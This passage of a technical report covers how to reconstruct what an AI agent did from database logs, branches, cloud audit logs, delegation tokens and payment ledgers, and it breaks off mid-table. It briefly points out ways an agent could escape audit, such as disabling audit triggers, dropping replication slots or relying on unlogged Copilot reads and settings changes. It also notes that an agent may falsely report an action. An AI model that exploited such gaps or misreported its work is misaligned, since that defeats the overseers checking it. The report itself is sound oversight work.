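**The "before" values in the table require PostgreSQL's REPLICA IDENTITY FULL setting.** By default, PostgreSQL logs the old values of only a row's key columns, according to AWS. The Debezium issue *Clarify presence of old values when not using REPLICA IDENTITY FULL* adds that even these are left out when an update changes only other columns. The default stream would therefore show the customer's new balance of 500 points but not the old balance of 620. Deletions would lose more information, because the event for a deleted order would contain only the order's number.

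The setting `REPLICA IDENTITY FULL` logs every old value. AWS says this roughly doubles the size of an update's log record, and the increase can be much larger if the table contains large values. Another option is to keep the snapshot exported with the slot and apply the events to it in order, which recovers the value before each change. This requires storing a copy of the database, and one missing event can make later values wrong.

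**Failed attempts and reads do not appear in the logical decoding stream.** A copy of the PostgreSQL manual published by begriffs open source says that logical decoding never includes transactions that rolled back. If the agent tried to delete every order and the database refused, the stream would omit the attempt. It would also omit a query that copied every customer's address into the agent's context, because the query changed no rows.

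Readers can also mistake the order of events, because the stream lists overlapping transactions in the order they committed. If the agent changed a row at 10:14 but committed at 10:20, its change would appear after one that a colleague made and committed at 10:16.

**Changes to table structure need separate handling.** PostgreSQL's *Restrictions* says that logical replication, which sends decoded changes to another database, does not carry over schema changes, such as adding or removing a column. In an example from *Logical Decoding*, in the manual for the PostgreSQL-derived database QHB, creating a table produces only a transaction with no description of the table. Bytebase's *Postgres 19 Feature Preview* lists the lack of schema replication as the main remaining limitation in version 19.

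An agent that removed the column of customers' phone numbers could therefore destroy thousands of values without producing any row events. Comparing schema exports from before and after the task would show that the column was gone, but recovering the numbers would require a snapshot or backup. The `TRUNCATE` command, which empties a table, leaves a similar gap in the record. In code that Apache hosts for a PostgreSQL derivative, the decoder receives a list of the emptied tables but not the rows they held.

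The slot must exist before the agent starts, because PostgreSQL may already have discarded earlier log entries. After a crash, PostgreSQL may send recent changes again, so a program that counts events has to recognise repeats by their position in the log. Two programs reading from one slot would each get only part of the stream, so an auditor needs a separate slot. If nobody reads from a slot, PostgreSQL keeps accumulating log files. According to the PostgreSQL manual, an abandoned slot can, in extreme cases, cause the database to shut down.

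### Connecting a transaction to a task

Like most system records, the two refund events do not identify the agent or its task. PostgreSQL's decoded changes don't even name the database role, the account that made them. There are several ways to supply the missing information, each with its own costs:

| Measure | What it adds | What it costs or still misses |
|---|---|---|
| A separate role for each agent | Audit tables and server logs can distinguish the agent from other users | Someone must manage each role's password and permissions; a role does not identify the task |
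| A task id inside each transaction | The event stream connects every change in the transaction to the task, including changes by triggers | The connecting software must add the id every time; later background jobs will lack it |
| Audit triggers | A table of old and new values with the role and time | Every change needs a second write, which slows the transaction and takes storage; the entry disappears if the transaction rolls back |
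| Statement logging | The text of statements, including reads and failed attempts | Logs grow quickly and may expose personal data; the text does not list the affected rows and may omit what triggers did |

For the refund, the task id would be the most useful addition. The software can insert it into an ordinary table or write it directly to the log as a message with `pg_logical_emit_message`. A transactional message would appear between the `BEGIN` and `COMMIT` lines of transaction 81520, along with the changes to the order and the loyalty points. A non-transactional message stays in the log even if the transaction fails, which would at least show that the task had attempted something.

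Like the gateway's task ids, this id should come from a program outside the agent's control, such as the one that holds the database password. The agent's role should also have limited permissions, because an agent that owns a table can switch off the table's audit triggers, and one that can drop the replication slot can end the event stream.

### Reviewing changes on a branch

The transaction log records changes already made to the live data. A database branch gives the agent a separate copy to change, much as YoloFS does for files, and a reviewer decides which changes to apply to the live data.

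Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Git4Data*, describe branches for MatrixOne, a database that stores table data in files it never modifies. A new version of a table consists of the old files plus files with the changes, so creating a branch means copying only the list of files. Git4Data adds four operations to SQL, the language for querying and changing databases:

- **Snapshot** gives a name to the state of a table at one moment.
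- **Branch** creates a new table from a snapshot, which can then change independently.
- **Diff** lists the rows that differ between two versions.
- **Merge** applies the branch's changes to the live table.

To compare a live table with a branch, the diff treats each as an unordered collection of rows. If n_live(r) and n_branch(r) are the numbers of times that an exact row r occurs in each version, then

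d(r) = n_branch(r) − n_live(r),

and the diff lists every row for which d(r) is not zero. For order 4182, the row with the status "paid" would have a value of −1 and the row with "refunded" would have +1. Unchanged orders cancel out.

The merge also uses the common base, the version from which the branch started. If only one side has changed a row since then, Git4Data keeps that change. If both have changed it in different ways, the operator can stop the merge, keep the live row or accept the branch's row. The choice applies to whole rows. Suppose the customer corrected the delivery address of order 4182 while the agent was marking the order as refunded on a branch. Accepting the branch's row would restore the old address, even though the agent never changed the address.

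Gou and colleagues note that a merge can also go wrong when the branches changed different rows, because the changes can together break a rule that neither breaks alone. For example, two branches might each assign the last item in stock to a different order.

A branch of the orders table alone would not show the trigger's change to the loyalty points, so the agent needs a branch that includes every table the triggers can affect. The team should test whether a merge sets off triggers on the live table. If it does, merging both changed rows could deduct the points twice.

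Branching and diffing were fast in the developers' own tests. Branching a 100 GB table took 0.2 seconds and 314 KB of storage, while a full copy took 114.6 seconds and 34 GB. After an update to 1,000 random rows, the diff took 0.19 seconds, compared with 316 seconds for an equivalent SQL query that read both tables in full. With a million changed rows, the diff took 3.27 seconds, though no person could review a list that long. These times are for tables with a primary key, a column or set of columns that identifies each row. Without one, the million-row diff took about a minute.

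### Intermediate states

A Git4Data diff loses intermediate states, as a comparison of file snapshots does, because Git4Data first collapses all the operations on one key into a single insertion, deletion or update. If the agent changed order 4182 from "paid" to "cancelled" and then to "refunded", the diff would show only "paid" and "refunded", while a decoded log would contain both updates.

If the agent was working on a live table, another program could have seen the intermediate status "cancelled" and told the warehouse to stop the shipment, so the investigator needs the log. On an isolated branch, no other program should have acted on that status, so the diff alone is usually enough for the reviewer to decide whether to merge. The log would still help explain how the agent arrived at a strange result.

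Saving a named snapshot after every step would preserve more of the history. But the database cannot delete files that a named snapshot uses, so the storage needed grows with the number of steps, and each snapshot would still capture only the net result of the changes within a step.

### How databases performed on BranchBench

An agent fixing one order needs only one branch, but other agents try many possible changes, test each and keep the best. *BRANCHBENCH* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this kind of work. Each simulated worker repeatedly creates a branch, changes its data or schema, runs queries to evaluate the result and sometimes deletes the branch.

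The benchmark's five workloads imitate software development, a search for the transaction that caused a failure, data cleaning, a tree search over possible plans, and a simulation with 1,000 parallel trials. None of them uses a language model, so the results measure the databases and not any agent's judgment.

The researchers tested four branchable databases and two methods available in ordinary PostgreSQL, and gave each workload two hours. Where they reported the number of completed steps for an unfinished workload, the table includes it:

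| System | Software development | Failure search | Data cleaning | Tree search | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolt | Completed | Completed | Completed | 170 of 1,000 | Failed |
| Neon | 25 of 100 | Completed | 26 of 200 | 33 of 1,000 | 348 of 1,000 |
| TigerData | Partial | Completed | 16 of 200 | Partial | Failed |
| Xata | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| PostgreSQL file copies | Failed | Completed | Failed | Failed | Completed |
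| PostgreSQL transactions | Failed | Completed | Failed | Failed | Completed |

No system completed all five, for different reasons. Dolt creates branches quickly but slows down when reading from many at once, and some of its reads took thousands of times longer than Neon's. Neon gives each branch its own computing resources, which keeps reads fast but makes creating a branch about 25 times slower than in Dolt. Neon's cloud service also allowed only 20 live branches at a time. TigerData limited the number of requests, and Xata disabled the researchers' access during the tests. These last three problems reflect the services' policies at least as much as their technology.

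*Agentic Data Environments* concludes from the same results that today's branchable databases "do not support agentic workloads". The two papers come from the same group at Columbia University, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The conclusion applies mainly to agents that explore many alternatives. When Ang and colleagues used only one branch at a time, other branches did not slow reads from it.

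Gou and colleagues report that Git4Data has since done better on a version of the benchmark. It finished the 1,000-agent simulation in 400 seconds, while Dolt did not finish within two hours. On the other four workloads, Git4Data was 8 to 19 times faster than Dolt. However, they ran those four with five agents and 20 steps, while the original tree search had ten workers taking 100 steps each. Dolt also finished the smaller tree search, in under seven minutes. The test therefore does not show that Git4Data could complete the original benchmark.

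For recording an agent's work, a database's speed matters less than its ability to show and keep the changes. Of the tested systems, Ang and colleagues credit only Dolt with full built-in support for both comparing and merging branches. Neon can isolate the agent's changes, but a reviewer would have to write queries to find them.

Dolt keeps the history of deleted branches, while Neon frees the space. In the failure search, which deletes every branch after testing it, Dolt still used 63.6 MB at the end. Neon's reported usage was zero, though its storage statistics are not fully reliable. A team using Neon would need to save a diff or the decoded log before deleting a branch if it wanted to know what the agent had tried.

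### Effects outside the branch

A database branch isolates only the database. *Agentic Data Environments*, by Ang and colleagues, describes an agent that uses a Python program to try out different table designs. If the agent returns to an earlier branch of the database but leaves the program running, the program may still hold information about the abandoned design. If the agent restores only the program, the changes to the database remain. The researchers therefore propose saving all the connected parts together, including files and the memory of running programs.

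Such a system does not control the payment provider or the email service. If the agent in the refund example changed the order on a branch but used the real services, the customer would receive the email and both refunds before anyone had reviewed the database changes. Rejecting the branch would leave order 4182 marked as paid, even though $96 had already been refunded. To prevent this, the harness or gateway would have to hold the refund and email calls until the reviewer approved the merge.

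## Audit logs of online services

After the agent in the refund example sends its email, the shop's own database and files contain no reliable trace of it. The email service has a record, but the shop can read only the service's audit log, not its internal database. The shop might use Google Workspace or Microsoft 365, which are packages of online services that include email, shared documents and administration tools.

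### The fields of an audit event

An audit event usually identifies an actor, an action, an object, a time and the client application that made the request. The table below breaks down one record from each service. The Google record is a sample from BlinkOps' *List Activities*, part of the manual for an automation product. The Microsoft record comes from a security test in Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which reconstructs how an agent identity sent a suspicious email on a user's behalf.

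| Part of the event | Google Workspace | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A user's account | A user's account and, in a separate field, an agent id |
| Action | `REMOVE_APPLICATION` | `Send` |
| Object | An application named "Blink Test" | An email to one recipient, with the subject "Here is your invoice" |
| Time | 5 July 2023, 05:32:34 | 8 May 2026, 15:27:05 |
| Client application | Not in this sample | The agent's application id and PowerShell, a command-line program |

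*Admin SDK API . activities*, the reference for programs that read Google's audit logs, lists fields for the client application's name, its client ID and whether it was impersonating a user.

Some fields tell the reader less than their names suggest. Microsoft's *Office 365 Management Activity API schema* warns that the client's network address may belong to a trusted application instead of the user's device. In Graeber's record, the address belonged to Microsoft, and he found the sender's real address only in a second log. The schema also warns that `Succeeded` in some sign-in events means only that the web request worked, and the sign-in may still have failed.

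The email record contains the recipient, the subject and the size (2,790 bytes), but not the text. A record like this could confirm that the agent in the refund example emailed the customer, but not whether the agent promised $48 or $96. It also wouldn't show that the email reached the customer's inbox. The response code in the second log, 202, means only that the server accepted the request.

Checking the mailbox might have been even less useful. The sender had set `SaveToSentItems` to false, so the Sent folder would presumably have held no copy of the email the service had sent.

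### What the provider decides

Unlike a database's transaction log, an audit log isn't needed for recovery. An email service can lose an audit entry and still deliver the email, so a gap can go unnoticed until somebody looks for the missing event.

The provider chooses which actions to log, and its choices change over time. Google (2024) added an event for each Drive file that its AI assistant, Gemini, reads to answer a user's request. Google added the equivalent event for Gmail messages more than a year later (*Updates to Gmail log events*, 2025). In September 2026, Google's *Introducing comprehensive audit logs for Gemini Notebook in the Workspace Admin console* (2026) announced such logs for another of its AI products. An investigator therefore needs to know what the service logged on the day of the task, which may be less than it logs now.

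These additions log what an agent reads, which records of changes miss. If an agent looked through other customers' emails while preparing the refund, the audit log could have an entry for each message.

The provider also decides how much content to keep. Microsoft's *Audit log activities* explains that events for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, include references to the files Copilot accessed. Finding the text of the user's prompt requires a different tool.

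Google also restricts access to the log according to the customer's edition, the administrator's privileges and the type of log. Until September 2025, customers could search Gmail events only if they had Google's security investigation tool. The employee who gave the agent its task may have no access and have to ask an administrator.

### Late entries and expired ones

Google currently says that Gmail, Drive and administrator events take a couple of minutes to appear in its audit logs, and it keeps the data for six months. Events about access tokens can take a couple of hours to appear. A program that checks the log ten seconds after the agent finishes may find no record of an email the agent sent.

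If the customer complains two months later, the shop can still find the email among the Gmail events. Google's separate email log search would no longer help, because its data go back only 30 days.

Google warns that some events have a small chance of arriving later than the stated delays, and that "in rare cases, events might not be reported." It gives no figure for either risk. The delays also change. An earlier version of Google's table gave a delay of up to a few hours for sign-in events, which now take a couple of minutes.

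Administrators cannot delete these log events or change how long Google keeps them. An agent with administrator rights therefore could not use those rights to erase its entries, which makes the log safer than many records on the shop's own machines. But a shop that needs the entries for more than six months must export them before they expire. Programs can request Gmail events only in spans of up to 30 days, so the export takes several requests.

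### An agent with an employee's token

An online service usually identifies who sent a request by the access token sent with it, a piece of data that lets a program use an account without the password. An employee who connects an agent to their email account gives it such a token. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* describes how the log can then show that "user X did Y" even though an agent did it. Auth0 sells software for managing identities, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its description is accurate for any service that records only the token's user.

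If the shop registered a client application that only the agent uses, the application's id in the log distinguishes the agent's emails from the employee's. This fails if the employee also uses that application, or if the agent works through the employee's browser.

A more reliable solution is to put both identities in the token. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard also known as RFC 8693, describe how a program can trade one token for another. It extends OAuth, a common standard for giving applications access to accounts. For the refund email, the exchange could work like this:

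1. The employee signs in, and the agent's software receives a token for the employee.
2. The software sends this token to the authorization server, the program that issues tokens, as the `subject_token`. It can add a token for the agent as the `actor_token`.
3. The server checks the tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this employee. The employee's token can contain a `may_act` field that names an authorised agent.
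4. The server issues a new token, which the agent's software sends to the email service with its request.

In the new token, `sub` names the user and `act` names the acting party. The relevant part could be

`{"sub": "employee@shop.example", "act": {"sub": "refund-agent"}}`

Jones and colleagues call this delegation. The agent keeps its own identity, and the email service can detect that it is acting for the employee. Under impersonation, the alternative, the token names only the employee, so the service cannot use it to distinguish the agent from the employee.

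A request without an `actor_token` can produce only impersonation. Including one doesn't guarantee delegation, because the authorization server decides whether the new token names both parties.

The `act` field can also describe a chain of actors. If the refund agent passed the email to a subagent, the outer `act` would name the subagent and an `act` nested inside it would name the refund agent. The service must ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow the request, but an investigator could use them to trace how the work reached the subagent.

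RFC 8693 defines how to exchange tokens but not what to log, so a service could receive a token naming both the employee and the agent and still record only the employee. Services also have no common format for describing agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an early proposal for one, points out that existing standards do not represent delegated actors consistently or define how to classify them.

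### Two possible entries for the refund email

Suppose the shop's agent sends the customer's email at 10:15:20. The audit log could contain either of these entries:

| Field | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:15:20 | 10:15:20 |
| Action | Send | Send |
| Object | Email to the customer, "Your refund for order 4182" | Email to the customer, "Your refund for order 4182" |
| User | The employee | The employee |
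| Agent | Empty | The shop's agent |

When an agent sends an email by impersonating an employee, the log could contain the same entry as if the employee had sent it personally. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need another record, such as a gateway log that identifies the agent and user behind each call.

The delegated entry still doesn't identify the task. If the agent sent 300 emails that day, all 300 entries would have the same agent id. Microsoft's record also contains a unique id for the token, which could help separate the entries by task. If the gateway obtained a new token for each task and recorded the token's id, an investigator could search the audit log for that id and find the task's emails.

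An agent ID also shows only whose credentials the sender used. In Graeber's test, the request came from PowerShell, and a person with the agent's token could have typed the command. The investigator would also need the trajectory to establish that a model requested the email.

### Google and Microsoft in 2026

Both companies now record at least some agents separately. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) covers flows, the automated workflows that employees build in Workspace Studio. In August, Google began giving each new flow its own identifier. When a flow edits a Drive file or sends a Gmail message, the audit event includes the flow's identifier and owner.

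A related setting, still in beta, controls whose name appears on the flow's actions. The default is the flow's name, with the owner's information visible, but administrators can choose to show the owner's identity instead. These changes do not yet apply to flows that existed before the rollout, so one organisation's log may contain both kinds of entry. The announcement covers only flows built in Studio, not outside agents that use an employee's Google token.

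Microsoft's equivalent is Entra Agent ID, which gives agents identities in the system that manages an organisation's accounts. According to Microsoft, each identity in the audit log has an `agentType` field, which is `notAgentic` for an ordinary user or application. Microsoft files agents' activity under the existing categories, so if an agent has its own user account, changes to that account appear as user events. Someone who reads those events without checking `agentType` could mistake the agent for a person.

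Graeber needed three logs to reconstruct the single email in his test. The mailbox log recorded the user, the agent's id and the recipient. The log of requests to Microsoft's API recorded the real network address. The sign-in log showed the agent's name and confirmed how the agent had obtained access. He matched the entries using the token id and a request id.

No field directly recorded that the agent had signed in on behalf of a user, so Graeber inferred it from two values in the sign-in log. One identified the caller as an agent, and the other identified the subject as `notAgentic`. He learned what this combination meant by trying each type of sign-in and comparing the logs. Organizations that depend on these distinctions should probably run the same tests, since Microsoft could change the fields.

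### Copilot reads that left no entry

Better identity fields don't help if the service never creates the log entry. In July 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman found that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file and returned information from it without an audit entry for the access. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that he discovered this while trying to generate log entries to test a product. The gap could occur by accident, but a user could also exploit it to read a confidential file without leaving a record.

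Pistachio reports that Microsoft classified the problem as "important" and announced a full fix for 17 August 2025. Microsoft declined to give the problem a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of security flaws, saying that it was not "critical" and that customers would receive the fix automatically. On a call three days before the fix, Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers about the problem.

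The AI Incident Database entry *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* gives the same date for the fix, but it is based on Pistachio's account, so it isn't independent confirmation. Pistachio also says that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the problem about a year earlier. If so, the logging gap lasted much longer than the six weeks between Korman's report and the fix.

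Fixing the logging does not recreate the missing entries, so an organisation that wants to know who read a file in early 2025 may have a log that looks complete but isn't. The log also records a file read through Copilot as `CopilotInteraction` and a file that a person opens directly as `FileAccessed`, so a search for only `FileAccessed` would miss Copilot's reads even when the logging works.

### Unlogged changes in Copilot Studio

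Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents, and Microsoft says it logs administrative actions there by default. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes how researchers at Datadog, a monitoring company, tested this. They created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's list of logged actions. Four kinds of action were missing:

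- changing how users must sign in to the agent
- changing the settings of App Insights, which can log the agent's conversations
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version of the agent.

Because of these gaps, someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users, switched off its conversation log and published the new version without creating an audit entry for any of the three steps.

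Datadog reported the problem on 2 September 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, rated it "important" and fixed the logging of all four actions by 5 October. Datadog also reported a fifth action, but Microsoft replied that it was logging this one as intended, and it corrected its documentation.

In November, Datadog repeated the tests and found that the log events for changes to the sign-in and App Insights settings were missing again. Microsoft said in December that it was developing another fix. By January, one of the two events appeared some of the time. On 2 March 2026, Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the fault. Datadog was still seeing the two events inconsistently when it published its findings on 10 March.

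### When a missing entry is evidence

If the agent in the refund example reports that it emailed the customer but the audit log has no entry for the email, the report may be false. The entry may also be late, the service may have failed to create it, or the agent may have used a different email service. Unless someone has tested that the service reliably logs an action, a missing entry does not prove that the action did not happen. Documentation alone is not enough, since Microsoft's list included all four of the missing Copilot Studio actions.

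A useful test repeats the action under the same conditions. For the refund email, the shop would send a message with the same kind of token and the same client application, wait well beyond the stated delay and look for the log entry. A test with an employee's ordinary mail program would be weak evidence of whether the log records emails that the agent sends through a programming interface.

One successful test is weak evidence that a service logs an action reliably, especially if the fault is intermittent. If a service failed to log one email in ten, three independent tests would all pass about 73% of the time (0.9³). The tests also need repeating, because all four Copilot Studio actions passed in October but two failed in November.

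The best time to test the log is close to the task. A gateway could send one test email to the shop's own address just before the agent starts and another just after it finishes. If both appeared in the log and the customer's email did not, the shop would have good reason to doubt the agent's claim to have sent it.

The same tests matter when the log does contain the customer's email. One entry shows that the service accepted an email, but the claim that the agent sent only one depends on there being no second entry.

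## Payment records

An email may leave an audit entry with only one company, but the two refunds in the example would leave records with the shop's payment provider, the card network and the customer's bank. An agent with the shop's credentials can add refunds to these records, but it normally can't edit or delete existing entries.

### From authorisation to payout

The customer's original payment of $120 by card would have gone through four stages:

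| Stage | What happens | Who records it | When it is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The customer's bank approves $120 and sets it aside | The customer's bank and the payment provider | Not yet: the shop can cancel, or the approval can expire |
| Capture | The shop tells the provider to collect the money | The provider | The shop can no longer cancel, only refund |
| Settlement | The banks transfer the money through the card network | The network and the banks | When the transfer completes, although a refund or dispute can send money back |
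| Payout | The provider sends the shop its balance | The provider and the shop's bank | When the shop's bank credits the money |

A payout usually combines many payments. The shop's bank statement might show a deposit of several thousand dollars without listing order 4182, so anyone checking a single order needs the provider's ledger.

When a shop refunds a customer through the payment provider Stripe, Stripe takes the money from the shop's balance and submits the refund to the customer's bank, according to its guide *Refund and cancel payments*. The customer usually sees the credit 5 to 10 business days later. If the bank can't process the refund, the money goes back to the shop's balance, which can take up to 30 days. The agent's claim that it refunded $48 could therefore match the ledger on the day of the task even if the customer never receives the money.

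Even the status `succeeded` isn't always final. For some payment methods, such as bank transfers, it means Stripe expects the refund to arrive, and the status changes again if the bank returns the money. Checking the status just after the task won't detect this, so the shop also needs to watch for later changes. Stripe sends a `refund.failed` event when a refund fails.

When a shop refunds a payment soon after taking it, the original charge may disappear from the customer's statement, with no separate credit. A customer who looks only for a credit could wrongly conclude that the refund never happened.

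### Why the ledger is strong evidence

Several organisations record the same payment, and each would lose money from different errors. If the provider recorded a refund that it never sent, the customer could complain. If the provider took $96 from the shop but sent the customer only $48, the shop and the customer could find the discrepancy by comparing their statements. To hide a false entry, someone would have to make matching changes in the records of companies with opposing interests.

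The amounts must also add up. Over any period, the shop's balance with the provider should satisfy

closing balance = opening balance + payments + returned refunds − refunds − fees − payouts.

If the balance was $1,000 before the task and nothing else changed, the two refunds would reduce it to $904, ignoring fees. A shop that expected only one refund would look for a balance of $952 and could detect the error from the $48 difference without reading the individual entries. Corrections also leave entries, so when a refund fails, Stripe records the returned money as a new transaction.

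These checks work only if somebody who loses money looks at the records. The duplicate refund benefits the customer, who may not notice it or may choose not to mention it, so the shop can't take a lack of complaints as evidence that the amount was right.

### Why the provider accepts both refunds

Stripe allows several refunds of one payment as long as their total does not exceed the original charge. If C is the charge and R is the total already refunded, a new refund r is within the limit when

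r ≤ C − R.

The first $48 refund is below the $120 limit, and the second is below the remaining $72. A third would fail because only $24 would be left. This rule cannot stop an accidental duplicate if the refund is at most half of the original charge.

Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds* also warns developers about duplicate refunds. If the server receives two requests for a full refund, it rejects one of them, but if the requests are for partial refunds, it processes both. Wix gives the example of a merchant who wants to refund one $25 item from a $100 order. If that request were sent twice, the customer would be refunded $50.

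A person who spots the duplicate quickly may be able to stop it. Stripe lets shops cancel some card refunds shortly after issuing them, but only through its website, so an agent that uses the programming interface would need a person's help.

### Idempotency keys

If both refund calls had carried the same idempotency key, the provider would have made only one refund. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns that result whenever the key arrives again. The table compares the two outcomes:

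| | Without a key | With the same key on both calls |
|---|---|---|
| First call | The provider makes a refund, but no response arrives in time | The same |
| Retry | The provider makes another refund | The provider returns the saved result |
| Gateway log | One unanswered call and one success | The same, apart from the key |
| Provider's ledger | Two refunds, $96 in total | One refund of $48 |

A key also helps while the first request is still running, when checking before a retry often fails. Stripe does not execute a request that conflicts with one already running, and the client can safely retry it later.

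Stripe may remove an idempotency key once it is at least 24 hours old, and after that it treats a request with the same key as new. An agent that resumed a failed task two days later could therefore repeat the refund. Stripe also saves server errors, so a retry with the same key may return the same error. If the agent then uses a new key, it could create a duplicate refund.

**The retry must use the original key.** Stripe's *Advanced error handling* says the company's software libraries can generate keys and retry requests automatically, which protects retries within the library. But the agent in the refund example made two separate tool calls, which the library would probably treat as unrelated requests with different keys. The payment server could avoid this by creating one key for each intended refund and storing it outside the model. The server should not identify a refund only by its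 order and amount, because a customer might have two damaged items that each cost $48.

Test results can also differ from live results. *Idempotency* (2024), a guide from the payment provider Checkout.com, says that idempotency keys last 24 hours by default in live use but only 120 seconds in its test environment. A retry after three minutes could therefore create a duplicate payment in a test but not in live use.

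### Missing reasons and items

The provider's ledger shows that $48 went back to the customer, but it may not show why. A basic request for a partial refund through Stripe's programming interface contains only the payment's identifier and the amount, so it does not record that an item was damaged, or which item. Stripe's website asks whoever makes the refund to choose a reason. If an agent filled in that form, the reason in the ledger would be the agent's own claim, even though the rest of the entry came from the provider.

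A card statement typically gives the seller, date and amount, but not the items bought. If an agent spent $80 at an office-supplies shop, the user would need the seller's order record or an itemised receipt to check whether it bought the paper they wanted or ink for the wrong printer.

### Commitments without a charge

Suppose an agent signs a user up for a free 14-day trial of a design program that then costs $30 a month. The seller might check that the card is valid, but the payment ledger would show no charge until the trial ends, when the user may no longer connect it with the agent's task. During the trial, the evidence is in the seller's subscription record and perhaps a confirmation email. Someone checking the agent's work should therefore look for new subscriptions as well as new charges.

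Hotel bookings with cancellation fees and goods that the buyer pays for on delivery create similar commitments.

Some payments between machines are designed to separate the purchase from the charge. etailment's *Mastercard* (2026) describes a Mastercard demonstration in which an agent bought social-media data and eight advertising images in nine payments to two suppliers. The agent used x402, a protocol in which a service requests payment and the agent replies with a signed promise to pay. The supplier can check the promise and deliver immediately, then redeem many promises together later. An account balance checked on the day of purchase could therefore leave out money the agent had already committed, and a combined payment might not show the individual purchases.

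### The signed mandates of AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds some of the information that payment records lack. Google developed it and is donating it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. An Alliance working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using AP2 as a starting point for its specifications, so the current version, 0.2, may change considerably.

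AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. A user who is present can approve the final cart directly. A user who wants the agent to buy something later, such as a pair of shoes when the price falls, approves conditions in advance. The second process works like this:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. They can list acceptable items and sellers, a price range or a budget.
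2. The user approves them on a trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code and not a language model.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout document with its contents.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that checkout and payment.
5. The merchant, the payment processor and the company that supplies the payment credentials check the parts relevant to them.
6. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts.

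Together, the documents can show what the user authorised, what was in the cart and whether the payment went through. A hash, a short code computed from a document's contents, connects them. If c is the merchant's signed checkout and H is the hash function, the closed mandates contain

checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(c).

The first value is in the checkout mandate and the second is in the payment mandate. If anyone changed the checkout price from $199 to $149, the checkout's hash would no longer match either mandate.

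### What a mandate proves

If all the signatures and hashes are valid, a mandate is strong evidence that somebody authorised the stated terms, but not necessarily that the user did. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key after the user approves. In a dispute over whether the user approved, the evidence would then come partly from the company whose agent made the purchase.

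A mandate also doesn't prove that the purchase served the user's purpose. The sample checkout in AP2's documentation is for $199 gold trainers in women's size 9. If the user needed size 8 and missed the mistake when approving the terms, every signature would still be valid. The agent drafts those terms, so it can write its own misunderstanding into the mandate. AP2 describes its approach as proof of "intent", but proof of consent to stated terms would be more accurate.

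The specification also leaves its users to decide how long to keep mandates and how investigators can retrieve them. Under its rules, an agent should not present another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one. This should prevent duplicate purchases, but it depends partly on the agent following the rule. AP2 defines mandates only for checkouts and payments, so the refunds on order 4182 would have none.

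### ACP tokens and markers in card networks

Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. ACP uses a payment token to limit what an agent can spend. Each token specifies a merchant, a checkout session, a maximum amount and an expiry time, according to ACP's *Delegate payment*. A token can currently be used only once, so it should not cover the monthly charges after a free trial.

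An investigator can use the checkout session's identifier to find the merchant's record of the cart. The request for a token can also include labels such as `"source": "agent_checkout"`, but these are free text in the request's metadata, so they are not independent proof that an agent made the purchase.

Card networks can mark a transaction as involving an agent. AP2 allows the message to the customer's bank to include a signal that an agent was involved, but doesn't require it. Mastercard's Agent Pay makes both the merchant and the customer's bank aware of the agent, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

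Mastercard is also testing a score in the United States that estimates the likelihood that an agent started a transaction, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard adds AI agent trust services to Agent Pay*. The score may help a bank decide whether to approve a payment, but it is weak evidence of who made a particular purchase. The need for an estimate also suggests that many payments by agents aren't reliably marked as such.

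### Use in late 2026

Purchases by AI agents grew quickly in 2026 from a very small base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), based on the fraud-prevention company's network of merchants, reports 197 times as many agent orders between 26 and 30 November as in the previous year's peak season. Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* reports that agents still made well under 1% of purchases at the retailers studied by Accertify, another fraud-prevention company.

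Only 20% of the agent orders on Forter's network used a commerce protocol in the week of 23 November. The share with AP2 mandates could be much lower, because ACP uses its own tokens instead. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a live purchase in which an agent bought a cup of coffee with Verifiable Intent, a signed record of the user's authorisation that is compatible with AP2. This shows that the technology works, but not that people commonly use it.

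For most purchases, an investigator should expect an ordinary card record. A separate card number can make that record more useful. Coin-Turk reports that Stripe's Link wallet creates a single-use virtual card when the shopping agent Instinct buys something, so the charge should be traceable to one purchase by that agent. Mastercard opposes single-use numbers as a long-term solution and prefers tokens such as those in Agent Pay, which it sells. Either method could help link a charge to an agent, but the user would still need the seller's order record to find out what the agent bought.

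## From raw changes to statements about the task

A payment ledger, a database log and a file snapshot describe changes in different terms. In the refund example, they contain two ledger entries, two changed rows and two changed files, along with many entries unrelated to the customer. The shop's manager would rather read a short list of statements, such as "the provider refunded $96 on order 4182". Converting the records into such a list can introduce errors even if every raw entry is accurate.

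### Many entries for one action, several meanings for one entry

Zeng, Chua and colleagues (2021), in *WATSON*, describe a program that groups entries in system-call logs into recognisable activities. They recorded people doing everyday tasks on Linux servers and counted the events in each session. They also counted what remained after WATSON removed noise, and how many events were in the representative pattern it kept for each activity:

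| Activity | Raw events | After noise removal | Representative pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
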